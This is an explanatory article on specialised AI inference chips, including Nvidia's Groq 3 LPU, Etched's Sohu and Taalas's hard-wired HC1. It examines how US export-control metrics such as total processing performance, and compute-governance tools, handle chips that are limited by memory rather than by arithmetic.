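# Specialised inference chips and the governance of AI through compute

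## Inference chips and the three kinds of control

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Governments do this in three main ways: they attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, try to track who holds AI chips and where, and restrict exports of the fastest chips. When officials wrote most of these rules, between 2022 and 2024, they were thinking of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a general-purpose parallel processor that developers use both to build AI models and to run them. Several companies now make chips meant only for running models, and a few have tried to build chips for a single type of model, or even for one model.

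*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out four properties that underlie the case for regulating hardware rather than data or algorithms. AI chips are detectable, because training or serving a large model often takes thousands of them in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it. They are quantifiable, because a chip performs a known number of operations per second. Finally, few firms can make them, because a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineer's review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) warns that this concentration is eroding, perhaps as fast as engineers could build the more ambitious mechanisms.

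Ownership is becoming more concentrated for now. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, a tally by the research organisation Epoch AI. The tally covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it leaves out chips from startups.

### Training, prefill and decode

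Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (about a trillion in the largest open models) that determine what output it gives for an input. The developer feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months across thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange their adjustments constantly, so training needs fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic. Regulators measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply.

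Inference has two phases that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy, and it caches intermediate results so that it need not compute them again. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. For each new token it has to fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory again, so the arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for data.

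Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supplies the numbers for a small calculation. Kimi K2.6, an open model, has about a trillion parameters, which at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one machine, can read its memory at 576 terabytes per second. One pass through the parameters therefore takes

500 GB ÷ 576,000 GB/s ≈ 0.00087 seconds,

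or 0.87 milliseconds, and the rack cannot make more than about 1,150 passes per second. Each pass yields one token for any given user, so 1,150 tokens per second is the most that a user could get, and doubling the rack's arithmetic speed would not add a single token. (Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but with hundreds of users at once the rack ends up reading nearly all of them.) The practical ceiling is lower. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, the GPUs reached only about 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth, which stretches a pass to nearly three milliseconds.

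Operators can ease the limit. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass, which roughly triples decode output. Batching matters more, because one reading of the parameters can serve many users at once. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, replies of 1,000 tokens and prefill run during the idle moments of decode, memory speed is the bottleneck up to about 870 simultaneous users per rack, and arithmetic speed is the bottleneck beyond that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at 130 users. The common claim that memory limits inference is therefore true of decode but often false of a busy server that reads long prompts.

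Designers can also raise the limit on decode speed by using faster memory. Most AI chips keep their parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM chips beside the processor. SRAM sits on the processor itself and is much faster, but it takes up far more room per byte, so a chip that relies on it alone can hold only a small part of a large model. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is an SRAM-based chip. Such chips can be excellent at decode but weak at arithmetic, so regulators who measure arithmetic may underestimate them.

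Developers rarely publish how much of their compute goes to inference, so its share of all AI compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which had taken the larger share the year before. At Anthropic, most compute spending in 2025 still went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The leading labs are a poor sample, though, because most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes. The analyst firm Futurum (2026) covers a wider market, but it measures spending rather than compute, and only on managed AI platforms. It estimates that training accounts for 41.4% of infrastructure spending on those platforms, down from 73.9% in 2022, and projects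 28.3% for 2030. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that inference takes about half of AI compute and that its share is rising.

### From GPU to hard-wired chip

A designer who knows in advance what a chip will compute can leave out circuits it won't need. The more the designer leaves out, the cheaper and faster the chip is at its intended work, and the fewer other tasks it can do. Engineers call such a chip an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), but ASICs differ greatly in how many kinds of work they can do.

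The GPU is at the flexible end. It trains and runs models of any design, but this flexibility takes up silicon. In 2024 the chip startup Etched estimated that Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, used a little over 3% of its transistors for the multiply-and-add step that makes up most AI arithmetic. The H100 has about 270,000 circuits for this step, at roughly 10,000 transistors each, which is 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Etched was selling a specialised alternative, and the other 97% is far from all waste, since any AI chip needs on-chip memory and wiring to feed its arithmetic. Still, the figure explains why so many engineers see room for specialisation.

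A programmable inference chip is the first step away from the GPU. It still loads its model from memory, so its owner can switch to a better model when one comes out. The designer tunes its memory and number formats for running models and can provide less of what training needs, such as room to store the intermediate results used to calculate each adjustment to the model. The owner gets cheaper or faster output but loses some or all of the ability to train. How much remains varies by design and can't be determined from the label "inference chip" alone.

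The designer can go one step further and fix the model's architecture, the pattern of its calculations, leaving only the parameters loadable. Etched announced such a chip, Sohu, in 2024. It was to run only transformers, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and nearly all its rivals. It could not run AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding model, or the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertising. In return, Etched promised that the chip would use over 90% of its arithmetic capacity, against about 30% on a GPU, and that one server with eight Sohus would replace 160 H100s.

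Etched designed Sohu as a bet on arithmetic over memory, and defended the choice with a calculation. The calculation assumed a model with 70 billion parameters, prompts of 2,048 tokens and replies of 128, with the prefill of one request processed together with the decode of 127 others. Each pass then needs about 304 trillion operations but reads only about 212 gigabytes from memory. Nvidia's H200 would need almost seven times its actual arithmetic speed before memory became the constraint. This result applies to traffic with sixteen input tokens for every output token, and weakens as replies get longer. Etched also acknowledged the larger risk that another architecture could displace the transformer, in which case, it wrote, "our chips will be useless."

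As far as the public record shows, no customer ever received a transformer-only Sohu. Etched's first chips came back from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, only in 2026, so the 2024 performance figures were projections. By the time it shipped a product, Etched had pivoted to inference chips that support a variety of architectures, according to Deutscher (2026), *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*. Etched's press release, published by VCAonline as *Etched Raises $700M at a $21B Valuation and Completes First Customer Delivery*, mentions "non-transformer designs" already running on its clusters. The trade publication Converge Digest names one of them, Mamba, which processes text without the transformer's central mechanism.

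It is unclear how much of Etched's original design survives. Converge Digest still lists a transformer-specific Sohu as the company's key technology, but the name doesn't appear in Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) or *From Zero to One* (2026). *Frontier Inference Clusters* describes arithmetic circuits that run at under half the usual voltage, which lets designers pack in more of them without overheating, and a pool of HBM and SRAM shared by all the chips in a cluster. By this account, Etched now sells a programmable inference chip. Its first rack went to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026, and a month later Jane Street led the funding round that valued Etched at $21 billion.

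The most specialised design is the hard-wired model chip, which has one model's parameters fixed in its circuits. The startup Taalas makes them. Because the parameters never travel from memory, the chip avoids the 0.87-millisecond wait in the calculation above and can write text far faster than a GPU. The owner cannot change the model, so a better one needs a new chip, but the old chip can keep running the old model for as long as anyone wants it.

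### Thresholds, chip tracking and export controls

A training-compute threshold measures the FLOP used to train a model. Lawmakers set the threshold, developers count their own FLOP, and a regulator enforces extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on models above it. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The type of chip doesn't affect the count, so the rule relies on hardware only indirectly, by assuming that the computation that makes a model capable takes place in training and can be counted. Both assumptions are shaky. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has an independent technical means of checking developers' figures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models, although these were plainly at the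 frontier. Reasoning models gain much of their skill from large-scale reinforcement learning, a further round of training by trial and reward that follows the initial training on text.

Chip tracking means knowing who holds which AI chips and where. The information comes from sales records, registries, inspections and, in newer proposals, signals from the chips themselves. Manufacturers and cloud companies hold most of it, and governments request it from them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported in April that the bill was still going through the legislature. Tracking works best when chip sales are recorded and inspectors can recognise the relevant chips. Even then, a register of owners would not show who uses rented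 chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

Methods for detecting what a chip is doing also focus on training. Ansari describes software that uses power draw, network traffic and chip activity to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. Researchers got that result in data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Inference needs less traffic between chips than training does, so it probably leaves a different trace.

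Under US export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, scores chips chiefly by arithmetic speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), and requires a licence to send chips above a set score to China and certain other destinations. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML. They rest on the premise that advanced chips are a chokepoint for AI development, which Chatham House disputes. It points to reports of widespread smuggling, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a strong model cheaply by making better use of the hardware it had. But it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, so its objection is to relying on them alone.

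A second premise, that arithmetic speed is a good measure of how useful a chip is for AI, gets less attention. It is reasonable for training but can be badly wrong for decode, as the Kimi calculation shows. Ansari adds that the controls depend on powers they do not themselves provide, including the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, to catch diversion through third countries, and to stop a buyer from pooling many weaker chips.

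### Why cryptocurrency mining serves as evidence

Inference chips are too new to have much of a record under any of these controls, but cryptocurrency mining went through a similar change a decade earlier. Bitcoin miners compete for new coins by running one fixed function on different guesses until a result falls below a target. They began on ordinary processors, moved to GPUs, and within a few years moved to ASICs that could do nothing else. Several governments restricted mining, most drastically China in 2021, and their experience is evidence of how well officials could find the machines and where the machines went afterwards. Etched made the comparison in 2024, predicting that AI would follow bitcoin mining, where it had become cheaper to throw GPUs out than to keep mining on them.

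The comparison with Bitcoin mining leaves out memory and networking, which account for much of the cost and difficulty of an AI chip. The input to a Bitcoin guess is 80 bytes long, and every machine can guess on its own, so a mining chip needs almost no memory and hardly any connection to its neighbours. One pass through Kimi K2.6 involves 500 gigabytes of data and, in Epoch AI's example, 72 linked GPUs. The mining computation also stays the same unless the currency's rules change, as Monero's and Ethereum's did, so a designer of Bitcoin chips can fix all of it in silicon and expect the chip to be useful next year. AI developers change their models every few months and need no one's agreement to do so. Etched took a smaller risk of the same kind by designing its chip for transformers alone, but it had Mamba, which is not a transformer, running before it shipped its first rack.

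## Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU and the US export thresholds

US export scores measure a chip's arithmetic speed, but decode depends on memory. This mismatch did little harm while nearly all AI chips were GPUs, because the ones with the fastest arithmetic usually had the fastest memory too. The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), which Nvidia announced in March 2026, does arithmetic at about 60% of the speed of the H100, a GPU from 2022, but reads its memory about 45 times as fast.

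### How the rules score a chip

AI chips fall under export category 3A090. The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which defines total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts. The score excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

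Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, provided the factory made them with modern non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
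| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters of data-centre chips in the two lower rows can sometimes use a licence exception instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800 TPP. Being specialised does not exempt a chip, since BIS lists ASICs alongside GPUs among the chips the category covers.

The 2025 text required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. This requirement was left over from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025 and formally rescinded in November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier, shorter list of countries, which includes China, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil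 and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers in those five countries whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sale. None of the changes the firm lists affects the performance cut-offs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already rewritten those cut-offs once because of a chip design. Under the first controls, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and introduced performance density, so that buyers could not get round the TPP limit by combining many small chips.

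SRAM sits on the logic die, so its area counts in the denominator of performance density, whereas HBM sits on separate memory dies and doesn't count. Replacing arithmetic circuits with SRAM in an inference chip therefore lowers both its TPP and its performance density.

### The H20

No row of the table covers a data-centre chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20, its next GPU for China, to stay below both limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, compared with about 15,800 for the H100. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9.

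The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but more and faster memory. It has 96 gigabytes of HBM, which it reads at 4 terabytes per second, against 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100. For a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes, memory speed limits the H20 to 57 passes through the model per second and the H100 to 48, so the H20 could write text for a single user slightly faster. It was much worse at training and at reading long prompts, which depend on arithmetic speed.

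In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government imposed the requirement through a notice to Nvidia, without changing the table in 3A090.

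In July 2025 Washington said it would grant licences after all, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then blocked purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS wrote the licensing rule for it in January 2026, and in May Washington approved sales to a small group of firms including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Deliveries had only recently begun by late August, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026).

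Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. In November it said it was no longer shipping them and left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Within a year, the US government went from stopping a chip with a TPP of 2,368 because of its memory to approving one with a TPP of about 15,800. The April 2025 notice is still the clearest official admission that a chip with a low TPP can be useful for inference.

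### How the LPU works

Nvidia developed the LPU from technology licensed from the startup Groq. According to Nvidia's technical description, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, about 280 times as much memory, and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second.

The LPU also differs from a GPU in how it schedules work. A GPU schedules operations as it runs, and its hardware caches predict which data to keep close. On an LPU, the compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, sets in advance where each piece of data sits and when each calculation and transfer happens. Data moves in blocks of 320 bytes between units that multiply matrices, units that do simpler arithmetic and units that rearrange the data. The hardware corrects for drift between the clocks of separate chips so that hundreds of LPUs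 can follow one schedule. As a result, response times vary little, which matters most for AI agents because they may call a model many times in a row and the delays add up.

An LPU's drawback is its small memory. One chip can hold a thousandth of Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation. Nvidia sells LPUs in a rack called LPX, which has 256 chips and 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. Kimi's parameters would nearly fill four such racks, leaving little room for each conversation's cache.

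For this reason Nvidia pairs the LPU with GPUs from its Vera Rubin generation. The GPUs do all the prefill, and the two kinds of chip alternate on every token during decode. The GPUs handle attention, the step that draws on the cached conversation, because the cache needs a large memory. They send the result to the LPUs, which run the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a large model's parameters, and return the output to the GPUs for the next step. Nvidia also proposes a simpler division for speculative decoding, in which the LPUs run the small draft model and the GPUs check the tokens it proposes. In both arrangements the LPU is a programmable inference chip, and Nvidia leaves training to the GPUs.

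### The LPU's score

Nvidia rates a tray of eight LPUs at 9.6 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit numbers, or 1.2 petaFLOP/s per chip. That is 1,200 trillion operations per second, so

TPP = 1,200 × 8 = 9,600,

twice the 4,800 at which a chip falls under 3A090.a whatever its density. Sending an LPU to China therefore requires a licence. (If the chip scored higher in another number format, the higher score would count, so 9,600 is a minimum.)

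The formula therefore covers the LPU, but only because Nvidia also gave the chip substantial arithmetic capacity. It ranks the LPU below the H200 and far above the H20, which would be about right for training but indicates little about decode performance.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | SRAM as main memory (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | none |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | none |
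| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | none |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | 2,500 at most | 150,000 |

If each parameter takes up one byte and the LPU serves one user at a time, Nvidia could reduce the chip's arithmetic to 300 trillion operations per second before it got worse at decode. At 150 terabytes per second, the LPU reads 150 trillion parameters per second, and to produce a token it uses each parameter in one multiply-and-add step, which counts as two operations. In 8-bit numbers, 300 trillion operations per second is a TPP of 2,400, exactly where 3A090.b.1 begins.

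A designer could therefore cut the LPU's arithmetic by slightly more than three-quarters and keep nearly all of its top speed for a single user. With a logic die larger than about 750 square millimetres, the chip would stay below a performance density of 3.2 and fall outside 3A090 altogether. The LPU uses its spare arithmetic to process several requests each time it reads memory, so the reduced chip would serve fewer users at once and each token would cost more. Nobody has announced such a chip, but the H20 shows that Nvidia will design to just under the export thresholds when the market is large enough.

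The April 2025 requirement might stop a cut-down LPU. The chip's memory bandwidth would be many times the H20's if SRAM counted, and even its links to other chips, at 2.5 terabytes per second, are faster than the H20's 0.9. But the government imposed that requirement on particular companies by notice and has not published a definition of memory bandwidth for it. A chip designer that received no notice could look only at the table and conclude that it needed no licence.

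### The January 2026 licensing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review licence applications for China under a presumption of denial, so refusal was almost certain. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The limits are just above the MI325X's figures, which suggests that BIS chose them to let those two GPUs through.

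Total DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with DRAM, whether that DRAM is HBM in the same package or ordinary memory chips nearby. SRAM isn't DRAM, so the LPU's 150,000 gigabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth don't count. An LPU tray does contain up to 384 gigabytes of DRAM, attached to the host processor and to separate expansion circuits. BIS excludes DRAM that a chip reaches remotely if the traffic already counts as interconnect bandwidth, and this exclusion probably applies here. Even if it didn't, an LPU's links carry only 2,500 gigabytes per second in total. On either reading, the LPU has less than half the permitted TPP and less than half the permitted bandwidth.

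The LPU has more trouble with the other conditions, starting with the date. In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, on January 15, 2026. Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPU two months later, and full mass production began only in August (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*). The LPU therefore does not qualify under the summary. But the condition does not appear in the regulatory text that follows, where BIS requires only that the applicant report how many units it has shipped to US customers. Only the regulatory text amends the law, so Nvidia would have a reasonable argument that the LPU qualifies. BIS could still refuse the licence, since case-by-case review does not guarantee approval.

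A volume cap also limits the total TPP an exporter can send to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product since US sales began. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the cap allows one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped to US customers. The flaws of TPP therefore don't distort the cap, and it works as well for an LPU as for a GPU. It is also strict for now for a chip that entered mass production in August. If Nvidia had delivered 200 LPX racks to US customers, it could send at most 100 to China.

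Applicants must also show that the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better technology for US customers. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so shipments sent directly from another country still face the presumption of denial. If Samsung makes the LPUs in South Korea, Nvidia would have to bring them to the United States before sending them to China.

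It would have to do that anyway for the laboratory test. An independent lab headquartered in the United States has to test, on US territory, a sample from every shipment and certify that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the application. The lab checks TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of any DRAM in the package. An LPU's certificate would be accurate, but it would show little or no DRAM bandwidth and no DRAM in the package, and it would omit the SRAM that gives the chip its value.

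BIS also requires customer checks, a list of remote users from China and six other countries, and assurances that no military user will get access. A cloud provider that buys the chips must promise not to pass on model weights "trained on the AI commodities" to anyone not named in the application. That promise would restrict the owner of an H200 but not the owner of an LPU, since LPUs run models already trained elsewhere.

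### The reported version for China

There have been two rounds of reports about LPUs for China. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips that it could sell there. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) cites a Reuters source as saying that the chips were neither downgraded nor specially designed for China. Two days after the Reuters report, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called it "totally false".

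On August 20 the news site The Information, citing two Nvidia employees, reported that Nvidia would begin small shipments of an LPU for Chinese customers by the end of the year and that several customers had placed orders. According to the report, Nvidia used the same silicon as in the Groq 3 LPU, because that chip already complied with US rules, but changed the software that divides the work between GPU and LPU. Vera Rubin GPUs are not available in China, so the new software would let the LPU work with processors that are available there.

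Nvidia called the report incorrect the same day. "We have no LPU sales in the China market today," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Tom's Hardware observes that this statement is narrower than Huang's denial in March. An unchanged LPU with different software would arguably not be a China-specific product, and "today" does not rule out future sales. But Nvidia rejected the report as a whole, and there is no public evidence of a sale.

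With a TPP of 9,600, the chip needs an export licence, so if the employees were right that it already complied, they must have meant that it met the conditions for one. Even with American approval, it was unclear whether Beijing would let the orders go ahead.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent access abroad to chips it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the new rule is meant to prevent customers from using data centres in third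 countries to get round the existing restrictions.

The rule, which also tightens what chip factories have to check, took effect on November 19. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips classified under 3A090, or servers containing them, will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres that share work as a single system count as one. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies when an owner later uses chips this way, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until January 19, and the firm suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up TPP.

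The limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 4.8 LPX racks, which Nvidia rates at 315 petaFLOP/s, or 2,520,000 TPP, each. It allows about 4.2 GB200 NVL72 racks, the type used in the earlier Kimi calculation. Each of the 72 GPUs in that rack performs about 2.5 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit numbers without sparsity, which makes 40,000 TPP per GPU and 2,880,000 per rack.

| At 12,000,000 TPP | LPX | GB200 NVL72 |
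|---|---|---|
| Racks | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5 exaFLOP/s | 1.5 exaFLOP/s |
| Main memory | about 610 GB | about 56,000 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 190 PB/s | about 2.4 PB/s |

A cap on total processing performance (TPP) limits arithmetic but not memory speed or capacity. At equal TPP, the LPU racks read memory nearly 80 times as fast as the GPU racks, while the GPU racks hold about 90 times as much data. Which type can generate more tokens under the cap therefore depends on how many users share each pass through the model.

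A rough estimate can use the 70-gigabyte model again, with one byte per parameter, and count only arithmetic and the reading of parameters. Each token needs 140 billion operations, so arithmetic limits both systems, which have equal TPP, to about 10.7 million tokens per second. The LPUs reach that limit with only four users per pass. The GPUs can make about 34,000 passes per second in total, which gives 340,000 tokens per second with ten users per pass and 3.4 million with a hundred, and they need about 310 to reach the limit. The LPUs' ceiling is therefore about 31 times as high as the GPUs' with ten users per pass, three times as high with a hundred, and no higher with about 310 or more. Real systems fall short of these ceilings, and the LPUs may fall further short because each pass involves traffic between many more chips.

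Nvidia's only published comparison of token output is for a different set-up, LPX combined with Vera Rubin GPUs, which it puts at up to 35 times the tokens per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72. That figure is for a two-trillion-parameter model with very long prompts and 400 tokens per second for each user, about the speed at which GB200 racks become limited by memory bandwidth. The GPUs are also a newer generation, so the LPU accounts for only part of the gain. Nvidia estimates that the Vera Rubin platform brings in up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt, and up to ten times with LPX added, which gives a hint of the LPU's share.

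Because the LPU needs a partner, the cap in practice allows fewer than 4.8 racks. By Nvidia's advertised speeds, a single Vera Rubin rack scores 10 million TPP or more, which leaves room for less than one rack of LPUs. A foreign operator could give Chinese customers roughly one of the systems Nvidia describes before reaching the limit. An operator with older GPUs could devote more of the allowance to LPUs. If someone built the cut-down LPU described above, its chips would fall outside 3A090 and presumably not count towards the limit.

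### Should the rules count SRAM?

Several BIS export controls already take memory bandwidth into account. Paragraph 3A090.c controls HBM sold separately if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. The April 2025 requirement mentioned memory bandwidth, and the January 2026 rule limits DRAM bandwidth. BIS accepts that fast memory makes a chip more useful for AI, so it has no obvious reason to ignore memory that is 30 times as fast because it uses a different kind of circuit. The most likely explanation is that BIS had only chips with HBM in mind when it wrote the rule.

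A buyer in China might also gain more from an LPU than its TPP suggests. The chip adds memory speed to the buyer's existing processors, and US controls on HBM are meant to deny Chinese chipmakers that speed. If software can pair LPUs with Chinese processors, as The Information's report implies, a moderate number of LPUs could speed up a much larger number of those processors. No one has published a test of such a pairing.

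A limit on SRAM bandwidth alone would be hard to apply because every processor contains SRAM. An ordinary server processor with 128 cores, each loading 128 bytes per cycle at four gigahertz, reads its smallest caches at about 65 terabytes per second in total. The limit would therefore cover ordinary servers long before it reached most AI chips. BIS would have to combine speed with capacity, or count only memory that holds a model's parameters. Which memory holds the parameters depends on software, which an exporter can change after the sale. A data-sheet number such as TPP has the advantage that the exporter and the inspector will calculate the same value.

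The history of the controls also shows the risk of adding measures one at a time. Nvidia slowed its chips' links after BIS set a limit on link speed, then built the H20 when BIS added a limit on performance density. If BIS added a limit on SRAM, designers would probably respond with a chip that is good at something else. However, each redesign lost performance that buyers wanted, and the H20 lost most of its training ability, so a rule that designers keep working around can still slow buyers down.

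Nvidia stresses the sales it loses under US export rules. Licensed Hopper chips brought in $2.4 billion in one quarter, and revenue that US firms forgo may go to their competitors. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei. But Beijing has also blocked purchases, so US rules do not account for the whole loss. China also backs its own firms' inference chips, which Baidu and Huawei are both developing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq*.

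Chinese substitutes are the more serious objection in the case of SRAM. HBM is hard to make and a few firms dominate its production, but any factory that can make an advanced processor can put SRAM on it, and Groq's first chip used a 14-nanometre process that was already old. A Chinese designer who cannot get HBM has good reason to do the same. This would take a lot of silicon, because at 500 megabytes per chip a trillion-parameter model needs a thousand LPUs just to store its parameters, and chips made on an older process would each hold less. Controls on chipmaking equipment make advanced wafers scarce in China, so a ban on selling LPUs would hurt China most while that scarcity lasts.

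## Taalas chips with one model built into the silicon

An LPU shortens the distance between memory and the arithmetic circuits, but it still has to move every parameter on every pass through the model. Taalas, a Toronto startup that AMD bought in November 2026, avoids this by building the parameters into the silicon. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024, and generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The HC1 appears to score well below the main US export threshold, and nobody can train a model on it. Its owner also can't replace the model, even if the developer later finds a dangerous flaw.

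### How the parameters get into the chip

A chip factory first makes the transistors and then adds layers of metal wiring above them, printing each layer's pattern through a stencil called a mask. Mask ROM (read-only memory) stores data in the wiring pattern. Whether a wire connects to a transistor at a given spot determines what the circuit reads there, so nobody can change the data after the chip is made. Video-game cartridges of the 1980s stored their games this way.

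The HC1 keeps the model's parameters in mask ROM and uses SRAM for whatever changes between conversations, mainly the cache. In an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, said that a single transistor stores a four-bit parameter and also does the multiplication. Taalas keeps the method secret, but the chip's transistor count fits the claim. Taalas says the HC1 has 53 billion transistors, including those in the SRAM, which is fewer than seven for each of the model's 8 billion parameters. Etched estimates that one multiply-and-add circuit on an H100 takes about 10,000 transistors. The HC1 must therefore either multiply in some very compact way or share its multipliers among many parameters.

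TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process that is several years old. At 815 square millimetres, the chip is about as large as a single die can be. It needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. A card with one HC1 draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2.5 kilowatts.

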